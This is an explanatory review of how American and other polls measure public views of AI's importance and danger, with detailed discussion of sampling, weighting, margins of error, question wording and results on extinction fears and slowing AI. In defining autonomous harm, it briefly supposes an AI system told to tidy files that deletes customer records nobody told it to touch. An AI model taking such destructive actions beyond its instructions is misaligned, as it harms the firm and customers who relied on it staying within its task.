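# What the public, workers and experts think about the importance and danger of AI, and whether AI or humans are the greater threat

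## Who is asked, what is asked, and how to read the numbers

Since the mid-2010s, pollsters and academics have asked ordinary people whether artificial intelligence (AI) matters, whether it will harm them and whether it could wipe out humanity. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, using a new database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023. Over half of the surveys in the database date from 2022 and 2023. The reviewers describe a young field with few repeated questions and no settled way to measure attitudes to AI.

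Polls about AI often disagree. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). A July poll by Bentley University and Gallup found that nearly four in ten thought AI does more harm than good, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Sampling error cannot explain a gap of about 15 points, and opinion doesn't seem to have softened between the polls, since both found more pessimism than a year earlier. Most of the gap probably comes from who answered and exactly what they were asked.

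### The people

The general public means all adults in a country, represented by a weighted sample. The general workforce means people in any occupation who are working or looking for work, except those who build or study AI. No register of AI experts exists, so each research team defines "expert" itself, usually by publications, conference attendance or job. Any result for experts depends on that definition.

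Confusing the public with the workforce can change a finding a lot. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked American adults how worried they were about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 29% were worried, 41% were not, and 30% said they were not working. Excluding those not working raises the worried share from 29% to about 41%. That figure still doesn't quite describe the workforce, because the excluded group includes job seekers as well as pensioners.

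Some polls reach neither group. According to the Fox News (2026) methodology statement, Fox News interviews registered voters picked at random from a national voter list, so adults who have never registered cannot take part.

### The questions

Three questions run through these surveys: is AI important, is it dangerous, and is AI or humanity the greater danger?

Calling AI "important" can mean that its progress matters a great deal, for example to medicine or competition with China, or that its risks rank high among public problems, alongside inflation or crime. Someone who wants the country to race ahead on AI and someone who wishes nobody had invented it could both call it important.

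"Dangerous" covers an even wider range of meanings. The harms run from daily annoyances, such as a customer-service chatbot that never connects you to a human, through lost jobs, fraud and lost privacy, to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its own future. If someone says only that AI is dangerous, we can't tell which of these they have in mind. Expectations also vary by topic. Among Annenberg's respondents, 16% expected AI to have a negative impact on medical research, while 69% expected a negative impact on personal privacy.

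Comparing the threats from AI and humans also requires distinguishing misuse from autonomous harm. Misuse is harm that people do with AI, as when a swindler clones a daughter's voice and phones her father for money. Autonomous harm is harm that an AI system does on its own, against or without instructions, as when a firm tells a system to tidy its files and the system deletes customer records that nobody told it to touch. Fear of misuse is partly a fear of other people, so a pollster who asks only about "harm from AI" cannot tell the two fears apart. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked about them separately and found more worry about misuse.

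### Finding respondents

For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, posts letters to a random selection of US home addresses, as its methods chief Courtney Kennedy explains in its *Q&A*. People can join only if invited. For an opt-in panel, people volunteer, often through an advertisement that promises a reward, and the pollster then chooses respondents from the pool. YouGov, the firm that conducts the CBS News polls, used its opt-in panel for the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Institute Poll* (2022).

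Either way, the sample is lopsided, and the pollster corrects it by weighting. If graduates are half of a sample but 35% of the population, each graduate counts as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3. Heavy weights are risky. In 2016, one participant in a tracking poll at times counted 30 times as much as the average respondent and hugely inflated Donald Trump's measured support among Black voters, according to The Argument's *How our surveys work*.

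Even when a pollster invites people at random, those who answer may not be a random group, because people can ignore the invitation. In July 2026, 85% of the panel members whom Pew sampled completed its survey. The response rate was 3% after counting everyone who ignored the original invitation or had since dropped out, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) cites Pew's own analyses, in which opt-in surveys had errors up to twice as large, on average, as probability surveys. Pew runs a probability panel, so it isn't a neutral judge, but Kennedy acknowledges that opt-in polls can do about as well at measuring the overall opinion of all adults. Opt-in polls do badly on young adults and rare beliefs, partly because some volunteers rush through surveys for the money, and partly because fraudsters now use AI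 to fill in surveys in bulk.

Most research on AI attitudes does not meet Pew's standard. Among the 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had sampling information, 18% used probability samples, 39% recruited online and made some effort to match the population, and 43% recruited online without trying to match it.

Weighting also corrects only for the traits the pollster weights by. CBS News weights by gender, age, race, education and past vote, but not by how much people use AI. That could matter, because in Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. An online panel with too many heavy users would make the public look more optimistic about AI than it is, even if the panel had the right proportions of women and graduates.

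### The margin of error

The usual formula for the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: if a pollster drew sample after sample in the same way, about 95 in 100 would land within the margin of the true figure. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters normally quote that case.

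CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults between 16 and 18 September 2026. The standard formula for a 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.25/2,051), gives about ±2.2 points, but the pollster reported ±2.5.

Weighting accounts for the difference. When some respondents count for much more than others, the result effectively depends on fewer people than were interviewed. Statisticians call this loss the design effect, and it equals the square of the ratio between the two margins, here (2.5/2.16)², or about 1.33. Dividing 2,051 by 1.33 gives an effective sample of about 1,540, so weighting reduces the poll's precision as much as losing about 500 interviews would.

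The figure is approximate. The pollster's formula for the margin of error, printed with the May 2026 poll from CBS News (2026), is √((1+CV²)/n), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. This formula rounds 1.96 up to 2, which puts the September design effect nearer 1.28 and the effective sample nearer 1,600. Annenberg publishes its design effect, so readers don't have to estimate it. It is 1.67, and the margin for 1,320 people is ±3.48. Without the design effect, the margin would be ±2.7.

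Small groups have much wider margins of error. Annenberg's summer survey included 213 adults under 30, and if the same design effect holds for them, their margin is nearly ±9 points. Changes over time are uncertain too. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68% between Annenberg's two 2026 surveys, but the 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7.

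The margin of error covers only chance variation in who gets sampled. It leaves out errors from people the pollster could never reach, people who refused, and people who misread the question. Pew's guide cites several studies in which the average total error was close to double what the printed margin implies, which would turn ±2.5 into about ±5. A margin for an opt-in panel also assumes that the volunteers, once weighted, answer as a random sample would. Some opt-in polls print no margin, according to PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls*.

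### Wording, agreement and opinions made up on the spot

Changing a few words in a question can shift a result much more than sampling error does. The cleanest evidence comes from split-sample experiments, which randomly assign each respondent one version of a question. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives a well-known example from January 2003. It reports that 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. That 25-point difference is ten times the CBS News poll's margin of error.

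Offering a list has a similar effect. After the 2008 election, 58% of voters picked the economy from a list as the issue that mattered most to them, but only 35% named it when asked without one. This is a serious complication for polls about AI, because an open question measures salience, meaning how readily a topic comes to mind unprompted, while a list that includes AI measures how people rate it once reminded of it.

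Agreement bias is the tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" regardless of the statement. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured it with 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. For example, some respondents judged the claim that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, while others judged the claim that he did not. Without the bias, both versions should yield the same share of people who believe he did. The shares differed on most questions, and the overestimates sometimes reached 40 or 50 percentage points. Hill and Roberts argue that the bias distorts estimates most for rare beliefs, where people who agree with any statement can easily outnumber actual believers, and that it is stronger on unfamiliar topics.

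Their remedy is to ask about both versions of the statement and assume that the bias adds the same amount to agreement with each. Suppose 60% agree that AI threatens humanity's survival, but only 30% reject the statement that it does not. The best estimate of the share who believe AI is a threat is then the midpoint, 45%, with the bias adding 15 points to agreement with each version.

Surveys about AI rarely take this precaution, and some results may reflect agreement bias. In a 2017 poll by the firm Morning Consult, 50% agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat. When the Centre for the Governance of AI had people rate 15 global risks in 2018, AI ranked around last. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list by the research group AI Impacts, sets the two results side by side. The samples and questions differed, so agreement bias may not explain the whole gap,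 but it would push the results in this direction. The CBS News poll of May 2026 has a milder case. Between 68% and 78% said "yes" to each of four motives for AI companies, both the flattering ones (easier tasks, medical advances) and the unflattering ones (replacing workers, more power for themselves). People can consistently believe all four, but some may have said yes regardless of the motive.

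Some people give an opinion even when they have none. The polling firm Ipsos regularly includes an invented politician in its surveys, and Dreksler and colleagues report that in 2022, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least "a fair amount" about this person. A "don't know" option gives such people an alternative, but only 11% of the AI questions in the database had one. Many people choose it when they can. In Annenberg's survey, 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI. Leaving out a middle option distorts results similarly. In a British survey by the Office for National Statistics, 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought them equal. If that 43% had been forced to choose, either side could have had a majority.

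According to one view in political science, people who make up an answer on the spot average whatever considerations are on their minds, so the answer isn't random, but a news story or the previous question can change it. Many people's views of AI seem more stable than that. Annenberg surveyed mostly the same people twice, about four months apart, and their answers on AI's expected impact on the country correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect stability and 0 none. Combining several questions into one score, called an attitude scale, would make the measurement more stable.

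### Who runs the surveys

Academics produced 92% of the public surveys in the database, though many of the polls that reach the news come from elsewhere. Universities such as Quinnipiac and the University of Pennsylvania, Annenberg's parent, run regular polls. Firms such as YouGov, Gallup and Ipsos poll for themselves and for clients, including news organisations. Fox News has a Democratic and a Republican firm direct its poll jointly, which is a sensible check on slanted questions. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running American tracker of AI attitudes. Rutgers University now leads a tracker, the National AI Opinion Monitor, which published the survey in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

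Advocacy groups also commission polls, and they have a stake in the results. A sponsor can choose the wording, put an argument before the question, or leave disappointing results unreported. Dreksler and colleagues warn about this kind of cherry-picking, though the research they cite on funding and bias comes from medicine. AI Impacts flags several sponsors of AI polls as possibly having an agenda. Pollsters without an obvious cause can also ask loaded questions. In April 2023, 69% of YouGov's respondents backed a six-month pause on some AI development after reading a message in favour of it. In a follow-up days later with modified questions, 58% did.

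It is hard to prove that a sponsor's interest affected a particular poll result. In the summer of 2023, three organisations tested the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov found 55% in agreement, the research group Rethink Priorities 59%, and the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, 70%. The institute's higher figure fits its cause, but the 15-point gap with YouGov's own poll could have other explanations. A different panel is unlikely to be one of them, because the institute used YouGov for the fieldwork. But the institute polled only voters, and the answer options or what respondents had read earlier in the questionnaire could also have affected the result. The published totals don't show how much each of these contributed.

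## How dangerous the public says AI is

Three American polls conducted between 13 September and 13 October 2026 measured how many people fear that AI might wipe out humanity. Their headline figures were 73%, 63% and 33%. Opinion is unlikely to have shifted by 40 points in a month, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in how the questions were worded. The same differences complicate every older poll on the subject.

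### Three polls in one month

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which respondents said how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of those surveyed, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

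Public First, a London firm, asked 2,064 people in an online poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September to rate the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity. The 63% combines the 17% who called destruction almost certain, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

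The 33% comes from an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults from Ipsos's probability panel, conducted between 9 and 13 October. Respondents rated several possible consequences of AI's growth. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC's write-up on The Pulse of NH, reports that far fewer saw a "high risk" of human extinction than of computer hacking (73%), the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) or greater economic inequality (54%).

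| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What people rated | Headline figure | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Their concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk | 37% significant risk or almost certain |
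| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | The risk of human extinction from AI's growth | 33% high risk | 33% high risk |

Quinnipiac's 73% is weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is, because concern doesn't depend only on probability. A parent can be very concerned about a 1% chance that a child will drown, while a fatalist might be unconcerned by a 50% chance of disaster.

Politico's respondents did have to judge the size of the risk, though "moderate" has no fixed meaning. Politico wrote that 63% said AI "could destroy humanity one day", a line that Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes. That summary isn't quite accurate, because the 63% leaves out people who think the risk is small but real, and they also believe that AI could destroy humanity. Someone who sees a moderate risk also doesn't necessarily expect AI to destroy humanity.

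If we count only the strongest answers, the three polls nearly agree, at 38%, 37% and 33%. Most of the disagreement between the headlines comes from including "somewhat" and "moderate". Similarly, in a July 2023 poll of voters for the AI Policy Institute, listed by AI Impacts, 43% were extremely or very concerned about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race, and adding the "somewhat concerned" raised the total to 76%. So about a third of American adults seem to hold a strong version of this fear, and roughly another third a weaker one. The polls may match partly by luck, since being very concerned is different from seeing a high risk.

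The figure is lower when people are asked whether extinction is likely. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Many people would call a one-in-ten chance of extinction a high risk, but few would call it likely. The poll ran from 29 May to 3 June and covered only registered voters, which may also have lowered the figure.

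Some of the 17% who told Public First that destruction was almost certain may have answered carelessly. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks the answers down by 2024 vote. Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters chose "almost certain" equally often, at 17% each, but 26% of Harris voters and only 17% of Trump voters chose "significant". Careless clicking would produce an even split on "almost certain", but so could a sincere belief that was equally common in both groups. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

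The format of the answers affects how many people report milder feelings too. In March 2026, 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, according to Texas Scorecard (2026). A couple of weeks later, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings and let them tick as many as they liked. 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". Apparently, many people who say they are at least somewhat concerned when asked directly don't choose "concerned" from a list.

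Surveys that ask for the probability of extinction also get very different answers, as two results in the list from AI Impacts show. In March 2023, Public First had people choose among six probabilities that an advanced AI would drive humanity extinct within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked about extinction from AI by 2100, and the median was 15%, even though the question covered a shorter period. Public First's 1% was the third-lowest option, and people may have taken the options as a hint about which answers were reasonable. Most people have probably never estimated this probability, so small cues can change their answers a lot.

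Answers also depend on the time frame. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The autumn 2026 questions, as reported, did not specify a time frame.

### Has fear of extinction grown?

A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 found that 61% believed AI's uncontrollable effects could be harmful enough to risk humankind's future. Quinnipiac's 73% is the share who were concerned, so the difference between the two figures does not show a 12-point rise. Measuring a trend requires asking the same question each time, and pollsters have rarely repeated questions about extinction.

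The longest comparison starts in 2015, when 44% of Americans in one poll were worried about AI as an existential threat and 55% were not. When Monmouth University repeated the question by phone with 805 people in January 2023, 55% were worried and 44% were not. That 11-point change is too large to put down to chance in samples of that size. Yet people had not become more pessimistic about AI in general. Among the other answers that AI Impacts lists for both polls, the share expecting more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, the share expecting damage to jobs and the economy from 72% to 73%, and the share expecting a worse quality of life from 54% to 56%. Even the second poll is now old. It dates from about two months after ChatGPT's release, when 60% of respondents had heard of it or of similar systems.

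By spring 2023, several pollsters were asking about threats to humanity, and their results already varied widely. In April, 46% told YouGov they were concerned that AI would cause human extinction. In May, 54% told Quinnipiac that AI posed a danger to humanity, while 31% thought it would benefit humanity. The 61% from Reuters/Ipsos is also from May. These questions differ about as much as the autumn 2026 questions do, so we can infer little from the 15-point range about whether opinion was changing that spring.

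YouGov has asked about extinction most often, and its results have gone down as well as up. The share who were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race was 46% in April 2023. It was 36% in a survey from 27 November to 3 December 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It was then 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025, when 16% were very concerned (YouGov, 2025). The June margin of error was about ±4 points. If the March sample was about the same size, the margin for the change was between 5 and 6 points, so the 6-point rise was barely larger than the margin.

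A chart that starts in 2024 leaves out the decline between 2023 and 2024. The April 2023 polls followed the sudden arrival of ChatGPT and were taken during a public argument about pausing AI development. Fear may have faded as news coverage shifted to other topics, and then returned. If so, the autumn 2026 figures could also be temporarily high, because all three polls were taken amid warnings from the heads of AI companies. None of the three has an earlier result for the same question to compare with.

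In March 2026, YouGov asked people how concerned they were that "a technology", rather than AI specifically, would end the human race. 41% were very or somewhat concerned, close to the 43% who had said so about AI nine months earlier. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, since "a technology" covers both AI and nuclear weapons. When YouGov (2025) had people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction in August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war. The small gap between 41% and 43% could easily be chance or a change over time, but naming AI doesn't seem to add much fear. These questions may partly measure a general unease about where technology is going.

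### More harm than good

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% in September, which is no real change given the margins of error.

The share saying "more harm" has risen by 11 percentage points since 2025, or a quarter of the earlier figure, though Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, calls this an 11% increase. Four of those points match a fall in "more good", from 38% to 34%, and the other 7 match a fall in "no opinion", from 18% to 11%. So the shift may have come more from undecided people forming an opinion than from optimists changing theirs. On Quinnipiac's question about education, "more harm" similarly rose from 54% to 64%, while "more good"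 fell from 32% to 27% and "no opinion" from 15% to 9%.

A longer survey series from Gallup and Bentley University shows a different trend. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

The Bentley-Gallup figure for 2026 is well below Quinnipiac's, but its respondents aren't necessarily more optimistic about AI. They were asked about AI's effect on society and could answer that it does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose. Only 9% said it does more good than harm. Among those who took a side, about 81% chose harm, compared with about 62% in Quinnipiac's March poll.

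Offering a middle option can also change how people answer questions about AI's effects on their own lives. In YouGov's survey of 31 March to 2 April 2026, 28% expected negative effects, 31% expected positive effects, 28% said neither and 12% weren't sure. In Quinnipiac's poll, taken a few weeks earlier, 55% chose harm. The two results would match if two-thirds of YouGov's neutral and undecided respondents had chosen harm when pressed. The ABC poll reported almost no neutral answers, with 50% saying AI was good for them personally and 49% saying it was bad. For AI's effect on society, 57% said bad and 42% said good.

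Changing the answer options can alter the share of people who are positive about AI while barely altering the share who are negative. In the survey where YouGov offered "very" and "somewhat" positive or negative, 46% expected negative effects on society and 31% expected positive ones. Earlier in March, YouGov and The Economist had run a poll that instead offered "entirely" and "mostly", plus an option for equally positive and negative effects. In that poll, 47% expected negative effects, but only 16% expected positive ones. People with mild hopes for AI are probably more willing to choose "somewhat positive" than "mostly positive".

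The Pew Research Center's main question, used since 2021, is whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who were more excited has halved since 2021, from 18% to 9%.

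| Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Bentley-Gallup: more harm than good | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Bentley-Gallup: the same, ages 18 to 29 | – | – | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| Quinnipiac: more harm in daily life | – | – | – | – | 44% | 55%, then 53% |
| YouGov: negative effects on society | – | – | 35% | 34% | 47% | 46% |

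A dash marks a year with no figure here. YouGov's figures are from June 2023, December 2024, June 2025 and around the start of April 2026.

It is unclear why the polls show different trends. Quinnipiac and Gallup found a clear rise in pessimism between 2025 and 2026. YouGov found an earlier rise, between December 2024 and June 2025, and Pew found almost no change after 2023. One possible explanation is that Pew's question measures a balance of feelings, which can stay the same while people become more definite about the harm they expect. Another is that opinion changes unevenly and each pollster measures it at a different time. Except in YouGov's surveys, Americans were no more positive about AI in 2026 than in 2025. YouGov found that the share expecting positive effects on society rose from 26% in June 2025 to 31% the following spring.

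### Another invention or a new kind of threat

In 2025, Gallup asked people to choose between two descriptions of AI. According to Gallup's *AI*, 49% said it was the latest in a long line of technological advances that people would learn to use to improve their lives, and 49% said it was very different from earlier advances and threatened to harm humans and society.

The choice combines two questions. Someone who thinks AI is unlike any earlier technology and will do enormous good has no suitable answer, and neither does someone who thinks it is an ordinary technology that will do harm. The first group could be large. In the same survey, 56% thought AI would change society more than the internet had, and 66% thought it would have more influence than robotics. People had to choose whichever pair of claims seemed less wrong to them, so the even split doesn't mean that half the country thinks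 AI is an ordinary technology.

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), about 70% of Americans agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 52% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, though people's tendency to agree with survey statements may have inflated both numbers. More people thought this use of AI would make life better for the average person (45%) than worse (35%).

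### Age, sex and party

Young adults' views have changed the most. In the Bentley-Gallup series, 30% of adults under 30 said in 2023 that AI does more harm than good, compared with 40% of all adults. By 2026, 47% of adults under 30 said so, compared with 39% of all adults. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of American adults, which implies that the share among older adults was about 42% in 2023, 30% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. Older adults were therefore still somewhat less negative in 2026 than in 2023, and the overall figure returned to about its 2023 level because young adults had become more negative.

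Samples of young adults are small, so an 11-point jump in one year could be partly noise. But other pollsters have found the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) found growing worry and falling excitement among the young in a June 2026 survey. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of people in their thirties and 53% of those aged 40 and over.

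Unfamiliarity with AI may not explain why people fear it. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 71% of daily users of generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that create text or images) saw AI as just another advance, compared with 35% of people who never used it. Gallup suggested that acceptance might grow as use expanded. But adults under 30 were the most frequent users in that survey, with 43% using generative AI at least weekly, and a year later they had turned against AI faster than any other age group. Perhaps the young people who use AI heavily still like it and the rest have turned against it. It's also possible that using a chatbot for an essay doesn't reassure someone looking for a first job.

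Age makes less difference on broader questions. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 80% were at least somewhat concerned about AI, and the share was similar across all adult age groups, according to Texas Scorecard. Answers to Gallup's 2025 question about a new kind of threat also differed little by age or sex, although Gallup asked it before the latest jump among the young. CBS News reported that views on AI in its September 2026 poll didn't closely follow age or party, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other things.

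Women are a little more worried than men. The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative outlet, reports Pew's finding that 33% of women and 27% of men expect AI to affect them personally for the worse over the next 20 years. Clearer Thinking, which studied worries about 16 AI issues, found that being a woman and being spiritual each predicted slightly more concern. Sex, politics and the other personal traits in its statistical model together explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned people were, so knowing them would barely help you guess how worried someone is.

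Clearer Thinking also found no significant effect of politics on overall concern. Several 2026 polls did find political differences, especially in concern about extinction. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

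The autumn polls put the gap between the parties anywhere from nothing to 24 points:

- In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.
- In the Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, but the two groups were level on "almost certain".
- In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

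CBS News reported that views of AI don't closely follow party, which is hard to reconcile with the 24-point gap between the parties in the Economist poll. YouGov conducted both polls, and the CBS interviews ended on the day the Economist's began. The most likely explanation is that party matters for some questions about AI and not for others. In the ABC poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking into computer systems and of large job losses. They differed far more on inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw as a high risk. Part of that gap may reflect the parties' views on inequality in general rather than on AI.

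President Trump called warnings about AI a hoax in September 2026, which may have influenced Republican voters. But a gap already existed in March, when 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would end humanity. Differences in AI use could also contribute. The Economist/YouGov poll that month found that 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal ones, and that regular users were much more positive about its effects on society. None of these polls can show whether using AI makes people more positive about it or people who are already positive use it more.

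### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually negative about AI by world standards. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes the first results of a Gallup and Microsoft study, which has surveyed people in 37 countries and will eventually cover 140. Most people felt good about AI and expected it to improve their country. Negative emotions outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

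Gallup's senior scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta were near the top for worry, and called the pattern uniquely Western. That seems premature, since results from over 100 countries are still to come. Diego-Rosell had not yet seen those from Germany or France, and two of the three countries with the most negative balance aren't Western. He suggested that people who already live with a lot of stress might carry it over into their feelings about AI, which could help explain the results in Egypt and Palestine. Microsoft also sells AI products and has an interest in good news about them, although the finding about Americans was unfavorable to the industry.

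In most countries, greater use of AI went along with more positive feelings about it. The exceptions are some wealthy countries with many daily users and a lot of fear, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West." As with individuals, the survey can't show whether using AI makes people more comfortable with it or whether they use it because they were already comfortable.

The Gallup survey measured emotions, which are a poor guide to what people think about extinction. In September 2026, Public First asked adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany Politico's question about the destruction of humanity. More than half in every country saw at least a moderate risk, and close to two-thirds did in the United States, France, Britain and Canada, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. There is no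 comparable figure for the mostly optimistic countries in the Gallup survey, so we don't know whether people there consider extinction unlikely or feel good about AI anyway.

Not everyone who sees that risk wants to pause AI development. According to Digi24, support for a pause was highest among the six countries in Britain, at 51%, but this was well below the share of Britons who saw at least a moderate risk.

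In Public First's poll, caution about AI mostly crossed party lines in Canada and Europe but was somewhat more partisan in the United States. Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to believe that AI workers who warn of human extinction are sincere, while Trump voters were more likely to call the warnings a marketing ploy. In all six countries, more people thought the warnings were sincere than thought they were marketing.

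## How important the public says AI is

In 2018, more Americans supported developing AI than opposed it. By September 2026, more than three-quarters wanted the companies building it to slow down or stop. When pollsters ask about the country's main problems, AI's risks rank near the top of some of the lists they offer, but hardly anyone mentions AI when asked to name a problem themselves.

### Support for developing AI

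In the 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, each respondent first read a definition of AI and five of its uses, picked at random from 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 41% supported further development, 22% opposed it, 28% took neither side and 10% didn't know. The examples may have increased support, since few people object to better diagnoses.

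In the same survey, 82% agreed that AI and robots need careful management and 6% disagreed. Across the European Union, 88% had agreed with a similar statement a year earlier. We can infer little from these figures about how fast people wanted AI to develop, because someone who wants it built as quickly as possible can still agree that it needs careful management.

Support in 2018 was highest among the well-off and the well-educated. It was 59% among people with household incomes above $100,000 and 33% among those below $30,000. Among college graduates it was 57%, compared with 29% among people with no more than a high school degree. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate may be less enthusiastic. After they allowed for other traits, being young and being a Democrat each predicted more support.

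Eight years later, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. These figures come from a poll published on 8 October 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans, and adults under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 and over.

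The 2018 and 2026 results aren't directly comparable, because people can support a technology and still think it is moving too fast. A 2023 poll by Public First is a closer match for the AP-NORC question. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reports that 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted to continue at around the same pace and 11% wanted to speed it up. Both polls let people choose the current pace, yet the share giving the cautious answer was nearly twice as large in 2026. Wording could explain part of that rise, but the questions are similar enough that opinion has probably shifted too.

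Another 2023 poll, by the AI Policy Institute, found that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 12% wanted to develop it more quickly. The reported answers don't include keeping the current pace, which could explain much of the difference from Public First's 33%.

People can want AI to slow down without thinking that nobody should build it. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey published in July 2026, 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it.

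### Slow down, pause or stop

Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted the companies to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

CBS News had polled Americans a week earlier and reported that most wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's result, because the 30% in its poll chose to stop AI only until a condition is met. Someone who expects safety tests to take six months could choose that option and still strongly oppose a permanent ban.

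In Politico's September poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The poll offered no option to slow down, and its pause option included a claim about AI's quality. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, people could say either that AI had become good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because advanced AI could bring important benefits. Someone who finds today's AI both unreliable and dangerous would have had trouble choosing either answer.

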